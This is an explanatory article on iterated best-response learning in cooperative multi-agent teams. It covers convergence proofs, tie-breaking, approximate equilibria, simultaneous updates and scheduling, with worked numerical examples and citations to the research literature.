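# Iterated best-response learning in cooperative teams: how agents that learn in turn come to coordinate, and where the process stalls

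## What is iterated best response, and what does it mean for a team to coordinate by it?

In iterated best response, several decision-makers, or agents, take turns adjusting their behaviour to one another. On its turn, an agent works out the best thing it can do given what all the others are currently doing, and switches to it. The procedure continues until no agent can gain by changing. Game theorists have studied close relatives of it since about 1950, and computer scientists now use it to plan for teams of robots and to train teams of learning programs.

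Agents in a team all earn the same reward, but they can still fail to coordinate. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) consider two agents with two actions each. The team earns 10 if both choose their first action or both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. Neither agent has a reason to favour one action over the other, and if each tosses a coin, they will choose differently half the time. The agents could communicate or follow an imposed rule, but Claus and Boutilier asked whether they could learn to match through repeated play. Iterated best response solves this game in one turn, because one agent keeps its action fixed while the other chooses the action that matches it.

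A team is coordinated in this sense when each agent's way of behaving is the best available reply to the others'. No agent needs to make a plan for the team or agree to one. This is a weaker condition than the everyday word implies, because a team can meet it with a mediocre arrangement.

### The terms

A policy is a rule that tells an agent what to do given what it has observed. We write $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ for the probability that agent $i$ takes action $a_i$ after observing $h_i$. A joint policy $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N)$ consists of one policy for each of the $N$ agents. We also write it as $(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ to separate agent $i$'s policy from everyone else's.

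In a common-payoff game, every agent receives the same numerical reward. When play lasts $T$ steps, the agents aim to maximise the expected total reward, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\big)$, where $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward when they together take actions $a_t$ in situation $s_t$.

A best response is a policy that gives an agent the highest return while all the other policies stay fixed: $\pi_i \in \arg\max_{\pi_i'} J(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$. There may be several.

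A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own policy: $J(\pi) \ge J(\pi_i', \pi_{-i})$ for every agent $i$ and every alternative $\pi_i'$. Control theorists who work on teams call such a joint policy person-by-person optimal.

A team optimum is a joint policy $\pi$ with the highest shared reward, so $J(\pi) \ge J(\pi')$ for every joint policy $\pi'$. It is always a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that could improve on it alone would raise the shared reward above its maximum. But a Nash equilibrium is not always a team optimum, and much of the trouble with iterated best response comes from equilibria that are not optimal.

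Most problems of interest unfold over time, and a Markov game, $\langle N, S, \{A_i\}, P, \{R_i\}, \gamma \rangle$, can model them. It has $N$ agents, a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A_i$ for each agent, a rule $P$ giving the probability of each next state after a joint action, a reward $R_i$ for each agent, and a factor $\gamma$ that discounts later rewards. In *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) describe a team Markov game as one in which all agents have the same reward, $R_1 = \dots = R_N$.

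In a Markov game every agent sees the state. Real teams seldom do, so they are usually modelled as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP), written $\langle N, S, \{A_i\}, \{O_i\}, P, r, \zeta_1, T \rangle$. Here $O_i$ is the set of things agent $i$ can observe, $P$ governs the observations as well as the next state, $r$ is the shared reward, and $\zeta_1$ describes how the game starts. Each agent must act on its own observations. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a Dec-POMDP always has a deterministic optimal joint policy, so agents never need to randomise to achieve the best team result.

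### The procedure

1. Pick a starting joint policy, by guesswork or at random, and an order of turns.
2. Fix every policy except that of the agent whose turn it is.
3. Find a best response for that agent. If it earns more than the agent's current policy, adopt it; if not, leave the current policy alone.
4. Pass the turn to the next agent and return to step 2.
5. Stop when a full round has changed nothing.

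When the procedure stops, every agent is playing a best response to all the others, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The caution in step 3 is needed because, without a fixed rule for ties, an agent with two equally good policies could switch between them forever and the procedure would never stop. In a team, each accepted change raises the shared reward, and the convergence proof relies on this fact.

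The stopping test can take slightly less than a full round. Nair, Tambe and colleagues, in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs*, count how many agents in a row have failed to improve, reset the count to zero whenever one succeeds, and stop when the count reaches one less than the number of agents. The agent that last changed its policy need not check again, because it is already playing a best response and no other agent has changed its policy since.

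### A game with two resting places

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, give a game small enough to work by hand. Two agents each choose $a$ or $b$, once, and share this reward:

| | Agent 2 plays $a$ | Agent 2 plays $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays $a$ | 2 | −10 |
| Agent 1 plays $b$ | −10 | 6 |

The team optimum is for both agents to play $b$. But both playing $a$ is also a Nash equilibrium, because if only one agent switches, the team's payoff falls from 2 to −10.

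Suppose your partner plays $a$ with probability $q$. Playing $a$ yourself earns $2q - 10(1-q) = 12q - 10$ on average, and playing $b$ earns $-10q + 6(1-q) = 6 - 16q$. So $a$ is the better choice when $12q - 10 > 6 - 16q$, which means $q > 4/7$, or about 0.57. If your partner plays $a$, the inferior action, 60% of the time, your best response is to play it too, because you can expect −2.8 from $a$ and −3.6 from $b$.

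The two runs below differ only in their starting point. Agent 1 moves first in both.

| | Agent 1's probability of $a$ | Agent 2's probability of $a$ | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.12 |
| After agent 1's turn | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| After agent 2's turn | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Start | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.08 |
| After agent 1's turn | 0 | 0.1 | 4.4 |
| After agent 2's turn | 0 | 0 | 6 |

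In the upper run agent 1 faces a partner at 0.9, well above the threshold. It compares 0.8 for $a$ with −8.4 for $b$ and commits to $a$. Agent 2 now faces a partner who always plays $a$, and does the same. In the lower run agent 1 compares −8.8 for $a$ with 4.4 for $b$, and the pair ends up at 6. Another round changes nothing in either case. (Sinha and colleagues print 0.9 for agent 2 in the middle of the lower run. That is a slip: agent 2 has not yet moved and is still at 0.1. The end point is the same.)

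The first mover's starting policy doesn't affect the outcome, because the agent replaces it on its first turn. When agent 1 starts at 0.1 and agent 2 at 0.9, the result depends on who moves first. If agent 1 moves first, it best-responds to 0.9 and the team finishes with 2. If agent 2 moves first, it best-responds to 0.1 and the team finishes with 6.

There is also a third equilibrium. If both agents play $a$ with probability 4/7, each is indifferent between its two actions, so neither can gain by changing alone. The team then earns $-22/7$, about −3.14, which is worse than at either of the other equilibria. Under the rule that ties change nothing, a procedure that starts there stays there, but one that starts slightly away from it does not. This equilibrium therefore matters more for getting the definitions right than in practice. The equilibrium worth 2 is a practical hazard, and how much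 a team can lose by settling at such equilibria is a separate question.

### Which parts are decentralised

People often recommend iterated best response because it is decentralised. "Decentralised" can refer to at least three properties, and a system can have any of them without the others.

Decentralised execution means that each agent acts only on its own observations when the policies are run. It is a property of the policies, regardless of how they were found, and a Dec-POMDP requires it by definition.

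In decentralised learning, each agent improves its policy from its own experience. The purest form is independent learning, in which all the agents learn at the same time and each treats the others as part of the environment. Claus and Boutilier contrast independent learners with joint-action learners, which observe what their partners do and estimate the value of combinations of actions. Centralised training instead pools information across the agents. *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (2026) distinguishes two forms of it. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the agents use information about the whole system while learning but not when acting. In centralised training and execution, they continue to share all information when acting, and a single joint policy controls them all.

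Iterated best response also has no central scheduler or planner to choose the joint policy or direct the process. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) describes iterated best response run this way. The agents first assemble a joint plan, each contributing its own part. They then pass the plan around, and each agent in turn replaces its own part with a best response. In a case study based on the rules for avoiding collisions at sea, the process settled in about three rounds. The agents there have their own preferences, so, unlike in a team, the process was not guaranteed to settle.

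Of these properties, only the absence of a central planner comes from iterated best response itself, and only in some implementations. The procedure never requires a search over joint policies, because each agent searches only over its own. But a single computer can work out every agent's policy, as it does in the work of Nair and colleagues. Their planning is centralised and happens in advance, while execution is distributed. At run time the agents know each other's policies but cannot see each other's observations or actions.

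The procedure is compatible with decentralised execution if step 3 searches only among policies that use the agent's own observations. It is also compatible, up to a point, with decentralised learning. An agent that does not know its partners' policies can still estimate a best response by trial and error, as long as those policies stay fixed. Nair and colleagues observe that the agent then faces an ordinary, if complicated, single-agent problem, so the standard methods for such problems apply.

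So the procedure has two requirements that independent learning does not. The agents must take turns, so they need an agreed order or something to pass around, like the joint plan in the collision-avoidance protocol. The waiting agents must also keep their policies fixed while another agent optimises. Otherwise the learner's environment changes as its partners learn, a problem called non-stationarity. Claus and Boutilier point out that Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the value of each action from experience, then loses its guarantee of arriving at correct estimates.

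### Where the idea came from

The earliest precursor of iterated best response is fictitious play, which George W. Brown described in a 1949 RAND Corporation report and published in 1951 as a way to compute the value of two-player zero-sum games. Robinson, in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved the same year that it works for those games. In fictitious play, each player in turn chooses the best reply to the whole record of the opponent's past moves. In iterated best response, the player replies only to the other's current policy. In the game above, if a partner has played $a$ ten times and then $b$ once, the best reply under fictitious play is still $a$, because the share of $a$ in the record, 10/11, is above 4/7. Under iterated best response, the reply to the latest move is $b$.

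In Brown's original fictitious play, players updated alternately, but textbooks later described them as updating simultaneously. *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* (Berger, 2007) traces how the alternating version dropped out of the literature. It also shows that alternating updates permit a very short proof of convergence for a large class of games, a proof that does not carry over to simultaneous updating.

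The shared reward came from economics. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed a theory of teams, groups that pursue a common objective without sharing all their information. Their *Team Decision Problems*, a discussion paper of 1955, was published in a journal in 1962. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) summarises what Radner proved there. His result covers a class of teams in which no agent's information depends on what another agent does, and whose cost is a smooth, strictly convex function of the actions (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). In these teams, the person-by-person optimal solution is unique and is also the team optimum, so there is no worse solution to get stuck at. The game with payoffs 2, 6 and −10 lacks this convex shape, so the result does not apply to it.

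In *Potential Games* (1996), Monderer and Shapley gave the general reason for convergence. A potential game has a single function that rises whenever one agent improves its own reward by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs, even if the agents' rewards differ. The simplest example is a common-payoff game, where this function is the shared reward.

Nair and colleagues brought these ideas to Dec-POMDPs in 2003 as Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP). JESP starts from a random joint policy and improves one agent's policy at a time. Nair and colleagues accepted a local optimum because the number of joint policies grows so quickly with the length of the task that searching all of them is infeasible except in tiny problems. More than twenty years later, Sinha and colleagues still build on this procedure.

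## Why does taking turns improve the team, and when must it stop?

While one agent takes its turn, the others' policies stay fixed, so the shared reward depends only on what that agent does. Keeping its current policy is one of its options, so its best option earns at least as much:

$$\max_{\pi_i'} J(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) \;\ge\; J(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

Every agent in a team earns $J$, so no turn can leave anyone worse off. If the agents' interests conflicted, this guarantee would hold only for the agent that moved.

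That does not yet prove that the process ends, because a number can keep rising forever in smaller and smaller steps. The rest of the proof is a counting argument.

1. With its partners fixed, an agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem, as Nair and colleagues observed. With finitely many states and actions, such a problem always has a best policy that is deterministic. The agent therefore needs to search only the deterministic policies, and there are finitely many of them: $|A_i|^{|S|}$ if it picks one action in each state.
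2. The agent switches only if switching raises $J$. The team can never come back to a joint policy it has left, because $J$ would then have to be higher than itself.
3. A finite list with no repeats runs out. When it does, a full round passes without a change, and the procedure stops at a Nash equilibrium.

The argument also covers random starting policies. An agent may keep its random policy if it is already a best response, but that adds only one policy per agent to the list.

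The list of joint policies can be very long. An agent with three actions and ten states has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ deterministic policies, so two such agents have about 3.5 billion joint ones. The proof shows that the process ends, but not that it ends soon or at the team optimum. Bertsekas's *Multiagent Value Iteration Algorithms in Dynamic Programming and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares each joint policy where the process can stop to a "local minimum" of the team's cost, with its own "region of attraction".

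### What ties can do

Step 2 depends on the rule that an agent keeps its current policy when it has nothing to gain by changing. Suppose we drop the rule and let an agent switch freely among equally good policies.

Taking turns causes few problems with two agents. If agent 1 has played a best response to agent 2, and agent 2 then cannot improve on its current policy, each is playing a best response to the other. The agents may keep switching between equally good policies, but the team's reward is already that of an equilibrium.

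With three agents, the process can fail completely. Suppose each agent chooses 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 if all three match and 0 otherwise. Whenever they don't match, one agent differs from the other two and could earn the team 1 by switching. Suppose also that an agent whose two actions would earn the same copies whichever agent moves next. Copying is always a best response, because it makes all three match if the other two agree, and both actions earn 0 if they disagree.

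| | Joint action | Agent who could complete the match | Agent who moves next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| After agent 1's turn | 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 2 |
| After agent 2's turn | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| After agent 3's turn | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| After agent 1's turn | 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| After agent 2's turn | 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| After agent 3's turn | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |

The last row repeats the first, so the team earns 0 forever. At every moment one agent could fix the problem, but it is never that agent's turn.

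If tied agents keep their current actions instead, agent 1 stays at 0, agent 2 switches from 1 to 0, and the team earns 1 after two turns. Bertsekas (2019) proves convergence under this rule in *Multiagent Rollout Algorithms and Reinforcement Learning*. He remarks that without the rule, the policies may cycle but their cost still converges to that of some person-by-person optimal policy. This holds for two agents but not always for three. In the matching game, the team can keep cycling while earning 0, and no equilibrium earns 0.

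Sinha and colleagues require only that agents break ties "with a fixed rule". Taken literally, this allows "copy the next mover", which does not guarantee that the process stops. It does stop if each agent keeps a fixed ranking of its own policies and, for instance, always takes the lowest-numbered of the best ones. Every change then either raises the reward or keeps it equal and moves an agent to a lower-numbered policy, and neither can continue forever.

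### Problems that last many steps

In a team Markov game, an agent's choice now affects which states the team reaches later, so it is less obvious that a local improvement helps overall. *Multi-Agent Alternate Q-Learning* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that a local improvement does help the team overall.

Let $V_{\text{old}}(s)$ be the expected discounted reward from state $s$ when everyone follows the old policies. Let $Q_{\text{old}}(s, a_i, a_{-i})$ be the same quantity when the agents first take the joint action $(a_i, a_{-i})$ and then follow the old policies. On its turn, agent $i$ picks in each state the action that does best against its partners' current behaviour:

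$$\pi_i^{\text{new}}(s) = \arg\max_{a_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\big[Q_{\text{old}}(s, a_i, a_{-i})\big].$$

The improvement then follows from a chain:

$$V_{\text{old}}(s) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i^{\text{new}},\, \pi_{-i}}\big[Q_{\text{old}}(s, a_i, a_{-i})\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\text{new}}}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma V_{\text{old}}(s')\big] \;\le\; \dots \;\le\; V_{\text{new}}(s).$$

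The first inequality holds because the new action is the best one available. The equality expands $Q_{\text{old}}$, the value of following the new joint policy for one step and the old policies from the next state $s'$ onwards. The same inequality applies at $s'$, so the team does at least as well with two steps of the new policy, then with three, and so on. As the number of steps grows, the discounted $V_{\text{old}}$ term goes to zero, which leaves $V_{\text{new}}$.

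The equality in the middle depends on turn-taking. Only agent $i$ changes its policy, so the new joint policy combines agent $i$'s new policy with the same partner policies that agent $i$ used when evaluating it. If a partner had changed at the same time, the agents would be playing a combination that no agent had evaluated, and the equality might not hold.

Since the chain holds in every state, the team never gains in one state by losing in another. One round of improvement per turn is enough, so agent $i$ need not solve its whole problem each time. Bertsekas shows that the agent need not even find the best action, provided it finds a better one whenever one exists. When no agent can improve its action in any state, each agent's policy is optimal against the others' policies, by the usual optimality condition for single-agent problems.

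Su and colleagues state the result without a rule for ties, but the three-agent matching game, which has a single state, shows that one is needed. Their main theorem adds the assumption that every agent has a unique best action in every state at the end point. Where that fails, they suggest adding a little random noise to the reward. Noise of size at most $\delta$ lowers performance by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.001$ the loss is at most 0.1. Their proof also assumes that every agent sees the state, so teams whose members see different things need a separate treatment.

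### Agents whose rewards differ

The proof uses only one property of the shared reward, that it rises with every accepted move. In a potential game, the potential function also rises with every accepted move, so the same proof applies. In the next game, two agents each play + or −. Each gains 3 if they match and loses 3 if they don't. Agent 1 also gains 2 from playing + and loses 2 from playing −, while agent 2 gains 1 from playing − and loses 1 from playing +. Each cell lists agent 1's reward, agent 2's reward and the potential $\Phi$.

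| | Agent 2 plays + | Agent 2 plays − |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays + | 5, 2 ($\Phi = 4$) | −1, −2 ($\Phi = 0$) |
| Agent 1 plays − | −5, −4 ($\Phi = -6$) | 1, 4 ($\Phi = 2$) |

Whenever a single agent changes its action, its reward and $\Phi$ change by the same amount. For example, if agent 2 switches from − to + while agent 1 plays +, agent 2's reward rises from −2 to 2 and $\Phi$ rises from 0 to 4. $\Phi$ is therefore an exact potential function in Monderer and Shapley's sense, and the proof still holds with $\Phi$ in place of $J$. If agent 1 starts on + and agent 2 on −, the process ends at $\Phi = 4$ when agent 2 moves first and at $\Phi = 2$ when agent 1 does.

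Each agent's reward here is $\Phi$ plus a term that depends only on the other agent's action. For example, agent 1's reward is $\Phi + 1$ when agent 2 plays + and $\Phi - 1$ when agent 2 plays −. An agent cannot change its own extra term, so for any fixed action of the other agent, the action that maximises its reward also maximises $\Phi$.

The proof only requires that $\Phi$ rise whenever the moving agent gains, not that it match the gain exactly. A potential in this weaker sense is also necessary for every sequence of improving moves in a finite game to end. If every such sequence ends, we can set $\Phi = -L$ at each joint policy, where $L$ is the length of the longest improving sequence that starts there. Each improving move reduces $L$, so $\Phi$ rises.

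Narasimha, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Agent Learning via Markov Potential Games in Marketplaces for Distributed Energy Resources*, study electricity markets in which households are paid to cut their demand. In such a market, the game may have a potential at each step but not as a whole. In any one state, agent $i$'s reward is $\phi(s, a) + u_i(s, a_{-i})$, and the agent cannot affect the second term. But if its actions help decide the next state, they also affect which $u_i$ it will face later.

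Narasimha and colleagues give two conditions under which the potential carries over. In the simpler one, the agents' actions do not affect the next state. In the other, the reward splits into a part that depends on the state and a part that depends on the actions, the next state depends only on the actions, and both the action part and the expected state reward have potentials. A team with one shared reward needs neither condition, because its $u_i$ is zero everywhere.

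### Best responses that are only roughly right

Agents seldom find an exact best response because they search for a limited time or estimate rewards from a sample of plays. A joint policy is an $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibrium if no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy alone. Small errors in each turn might lead to a small $\varepsilon$ at the end.

Taking turns can make the team worse off when agents only approximate their best responses. Suppose two agents each have 26 numbered actions. The team earns 10 if both play 1, 9.9 if agent 1 switches to 2, and 9.8 if agent 2 then does the same. The reward keeps falling by 0.1 with each alternating switch until both play 26 and earn 5. Every other combination earns 0. If each agent's choice earns 0.1 less than its best response, the pair can go from both playing 1 to both playing 26 in 50 turns, losing half its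 reward.

The remedy is to compare the proposed policy with the current one and switch only if the estimated gain exceeds a fixed margin larger than the measurement error. Because the estimates are noisy, a smaller apparent gain may be a real loss. The margin ensures that every accepted change raises the shared reward by at least some fixed amount, and since the reward has a maximum, the number of changes is finite. The drawback is that the process may stop while gains smaller than the margin are still possible.

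Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, use this idea in an algorithm called Nash coordinate ascent (Nash-CA). It works for any Markov game with a potential, including team games. Each pass goes as follows.

1. The agents play their current joint policy many times and estimate what it earns.
2. For each agent in turn, the others hold still while it runs a standard single-agent learning method and comes up with a new policy.
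3. The agents play again, with that one policy replaced, to estimate the gain.
4. If the largest estimated gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, the agent it belongs to adopts its new policy and everyone else stays put. Otherwise the algorithm stops.

Nash-CA differs slightly from the round-robin procedure because all the agents prepare a reply to the same joint policy, and only the most useful reply takes effect.

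With high probability, the algorithm stops within $4\Phi_{\max}/\varepsilon$ passes at an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, where $\Phi_{\max}$ is the range of the potential. A bound like this follows if each of the two estimates used to measure a gain is off by at most $\varepsilon/8$. A measured gain above $\varepsilon/2$ is then a true gain above $\varepsilon/4$, and the potential can rise by that much at most $4\Phi_{\max}/\varepsilon$ times. For a team that earns at most 1 per step over ten steps, $\Phi_{\max} \le 10$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the bound is at most 80 passes.

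For small $\varepsilon$, the number of episodes the agents must play is of order

$$\frac{\Phi_{\max} H^3 |S| \sum_i |A_i|}{\varepsilon^3},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. The important part is the sum over agents. Ten agents with five actions each contribute 50 to the formula, whereas they have $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million, joint actions. In games without a potential nothing like this is possible in general: the number of samples needed to find an approximate equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of agents, even if they play only once.

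Song and colleagues also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of $H^2 \sum_i |A_i| / \varepsilon^2$ episodes to find a deterministic equilibrium of a team game, so none can scale much better with the number of actions. Their hard cases resemble the three-agent matching game but are larger. A few joint actions give slightly higher rewards than the rest, and from any other joint action, a single agent can reach one of them by switching its own action. So only those few are deterministic equilibria, and the agents have to find them by sampling noisy rewards. A gap remains between the $1/\varepsilon^2$ in this lower bound and the $1/\varepsilon^3$ in the upper bound, and it is large when $\varepsilon$ is small.

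### One coordinator and many followers

The same accept-or-reject idea appears in a setting where one agent cannot see most of its team. Anand and Karmarkar (2026), in *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling*, consider a global agent, such as the controller of a robot fleet or a power grid, and $n$ identical local agents. The shared reward has one part that depends on the global agent's state and action, and another that is an average over the local agents. Each local agent's term in the average depends on that agent's state and action and on the global agent's state.

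Each local agent sees its own state and the global agent's. The global agent sees its own state and those of only $k$ randomly sampled local agents at a time.

Taking turns among $n+1$ agents could be very slow. Since the local agents are interchangeable, Anand and Karmarkar give them all one policy, which leaves two players, the global agent and a representative local one. In their algorithm, ALTERNATING-MARL, these two take turns. On its turn, the global agent solves a smaller problem with only $k$ local agents. The local agent's turn is harder because the global agent reacts to $k$ local states, and a single local agent knows only one of them. The algorithm therefore simulates $k$ copies of the local agent, which act one after another within each time step.

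After each turn the algorithm compares the new estimated value with the old one, using a margin of $2\eta$. It rejects the new policy if the value has fallen by more than the margin and accepts it if the value has risen by more than the margin. If the difference lies within the margin, it stops. The result is, with high probability, a $2\eta$-approximate equilibrium among policies that respect these limits on what each agent sees, with

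$$\eta = \frac{2\tilde r}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|S_l||A_g|\sqrt{k})}{2k}} + \frac{5}{\sqrt{k}}\right)$$

Here $|S_l|$ is the number of states a local agent can be in, $|A_g|$ is the number of actions the global agent can take, and $\tilde r$ is the largest reward per step. Apart from a logarithm, the error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$ and does not depend on $n$.

The theorem's constants are large. With $\tilde r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$, five local states, five global actions and $k = 100$, $\eta$ is about 135, while the team's total reward cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. No gain can exceed a margin of 270, so the algorithm as written would stop at its first comparison and return the uniformly random policies it started with. Those policies satisfy the theorem, but so does every other joint policy. For the guarantee to exclude any policy with the other settings unchanged, the global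 agent would have to see roughly 83,000 local agents. The theorem is therefore much more informative about how the error scales with $k$ than about the error at a realistic $k$. A user could choose a smaller margin, but the proof does not cover that choice.

Seeing more agents also takes more samples. The number grows like the smaller of $|S_l|^k$ and $k$ to a power a little above $2|S_l|$. Anand and Karmarkar suggest letting $k$ grow like $\log n$, which keeps the number of samples polylogarithmic in $n$, but the error then falls only as $1/\sqrt{\log n}$.

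### Where the guarantee ends

Suppose two agents each show heads or tails. Agent 1 earns 1 if the coins match and −1 if they differ, and agent 2 earns the opposite. Both start on heads. Agent 2 switches to tails, agent 1 follows, agent 2 switches back to heads, and agent 1 follows again, which returns them to the start. Each switch raises the switching agent's payoff by 2, so the cycle repeats forever. A tie-breaking rule cannot stop it because there are no ties.

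The movers' gains around the loop add up to 8, so the game has no exact potential. If it had one, each mover's gain would equal the change in the potential, and those changes would add up to zero because the loop ends where it started.

Most real groups lie somewhere between this game and a pure team. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Markov α-Potential Games*, measure how far a game is from having a potential. For a Markov game in which $V_i$ is agent $i$'s total discounted reward, $\alpha$ is the smallest number for which some function $\Phi$ satisfies

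$$\Big|\big[V_i(s, \pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(s, \pi_i, \pi_{-i})\big] - \big[\Phi(s, \pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(s, \pi_i, \pi_{-i})\big]\Big| \le \alpha$$

for every state, every agent and every change of policy by that agent alone. They prove that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has such an $\alpha$ and a $\Phi$ that attains it. Markov potential games, including all teams, have $\alpha = 0$. For the coin game, played once, $\alpha$ is exactly 2. The gains around the loop exceed the changes in $\Phi$ by 8 in total, so at least one of the four moves must be off by 2 or more, and setting $\Phi = 0$ everywhere achieves 2.

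Agents can use $\alpha$ to treat conflict of interest like measurement error, by accepting a change only when it gains them more than $\alpha + \varepsilon$. Every accepted change then raises $\Phi$ by more than $\varepsilon$, so the process must stop. When it does, no agent can gain more than $\alpha + \varepsilon$ by changing alone. When $\alpha$ is small, agents give up little by following this rule, but in the coin game it forbids every move, since no gain exceeds 2.

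Guo and colleagues also propose a similar algorithm. At each step, it finds the agent and state where a one-step change would help that agent most, and changes only that agent's behaviour in that state. This takes much less work than Nash-CA, in which every agent solves a complete learning problem on each pass.

They apply the measure to teams whose members have slightly different tastes. Each agent's reward per step is the team's reward plus a private term of magnitude at most $\kappa$, and they prove that $\alpha \le 2\kappa/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is 20, which is useless if the team can earn at most 10. But in a three-agent example with $\kappa = 0.1$, the $\alpha$ they computed numerically grew far more slowly with $\gamma$ than the bound does. A simple argument explains at least part of the difference. If $\Phi$ is the team's own discounted reward,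 the rest of $V_i$ is the private part, which always lies between $-\kappa/(1-\gamma)$ and $\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. No change of policy can therefore shift it by more than $2\kappa/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 when $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

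## What happens when agents update at the same time?

Without an agreed order of turns, all the agents in a team may update at once, each responding to actions that its partners are about to change. In the matching game from the beginning, the team earns 10 if two agents choose the same action and nothing otherwise. Suppose agent 1 starts on action 1 and agent 2 on action 2. Each agent's best response is to switch to the other's action, so they swap and still don't match. In the next round they swap back, and they go on earning 0 forever. If they took turns, the first switch would make their actions match and earn the team 10.

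When two agents update simultaneously, they carry out two separate, interleaved runs of turn-taking. In one run, agent 1's action in round 1 is a reply to agent 2's action in round 0, agent 2's action in round 2 is a reply to that, and so on. The other run starts with agent 2's reply in round 1 to agent 1's action in round 0. Each run reaches an equilibrium, as turn-taking always does in a team, but the two may reach different ones. In the matching game, one run settles on both agents playing 1 and the other on both playing 2, so in every round one agent plays 1 while the other plays 2.

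Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025) prove in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games* that a two-step cycle is the usual outcome in large two-player games whose potential takes random values. If the players have enough actions, they enter one within $\log\varepsilon/\log(3/4)$ rounds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is about ten rounds. Simultaneous updating is equivalent to two interleaved runs of turn-by-turn updating, and these seldom end at the same equilibrium because large random games have many equilibria (about 25 on average with 50 actions each).

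With three or more players, simultaneous updating no longer splits into two runs, because each agent replies to several others at once. In simulated random games with three or four players and 50 actions each, Ashkenazi-Golan and her colleagues found that simultaneous best responses usually reached an equilibrium, but they have not proved this. The result depends on the payoffs being random. Suppose four agents sit in a ring, each playing 0 or 1, and the team earns 1 for every neighbouring pair that matches. If they start at 0, 1, 0, 1, every agent disagrees with both neighbours, so all four switch at every step, forever.

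### Changing only some of the time

A simple remedy is inertia, where an agent that could gain by switching does so only with some probability and otherwise keeps its current policy. Suppose the two mismatched agents each switch with probability 1/2. If both switch or neither does, they still don't match. If exactly one switches, they match, and neither has a reason to switch again. That happens with probability 1/2 in each round, so they take two rounds on average to match. The chance that they still haven't matched after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

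If each agent switches with probability $p$, the chance of a match in each round is $2p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. Agents that switch with a higher probability take longer to match on average. At $p = 0.9$ the chance is 0.18, and the expected wait is about 5.6 rounds.

The same idea works for larger teams. From any joint policy, a finite sequence of improving moves by one agent at a time leads to an equilibrium. With inertia, there is always some chance that the right agent moves alone at each step of that sequence, so with unlimited rounds the whole sequence eventually happens. Among $N$ agents, an agent that wants to move does so alone with probability at least $p(1-p)^{N-1}$, which for ten agents is about 1 in 1,000 at $p = 1/2$ and 1 in 26 at $p = 1/10$. These are worst-case figures, since many simultaneous moves do no harm.

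### Schedules for large networks of agents

Whether simultaneous moves do harm depends on which agents affect each other, and this matters most in distributed constraint optimisation. There, each agent controls some variables, such as the direction a sensor points, and the team's reward is a sum of terms that each involve only a few neighbouring agents. Chapman, Rogers and colleagues show in *A unifying framework for iterative approximate best–response algorithms* that these problems are potential games. They classify the existing algorithms partly by schedule, the rule for which agents may change their variables and when.

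| Schedule | Who may change in a round | Effect when agents play best responses |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | Everyone | Can cycle forever, as in the ring |
| Parallel random | Each agent with probability $p$ | Reaches an equilibrium eventually, but the reward can fall on the way |
| Sequential random | One agent, at a randomly chosen time | Reward never falls, but agents that don't affect each other still wait |
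| Maximum gain | Any agent that could gain more than each of its neighbours | Reward never falls and distant agents move together, but agents must exchange their possible gains |

The parallel random schedule is the same as inertia. Agents only need to tell each other their current choices. The maximum-gain schedule requires more communication, but neighbours never change their choices at the same time, so every change helps the team.

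In Chapman and colleagues' pseudocode for the maximum-gain algorithm, an agent moves only if its gain is strictly larger than its neighbours' gains. In the matching game, both agents could gain 10, so neither would ever move. They need a tie-breaking rule, such as letting the lower-numbered agent go first.

### Learning a best response in phases

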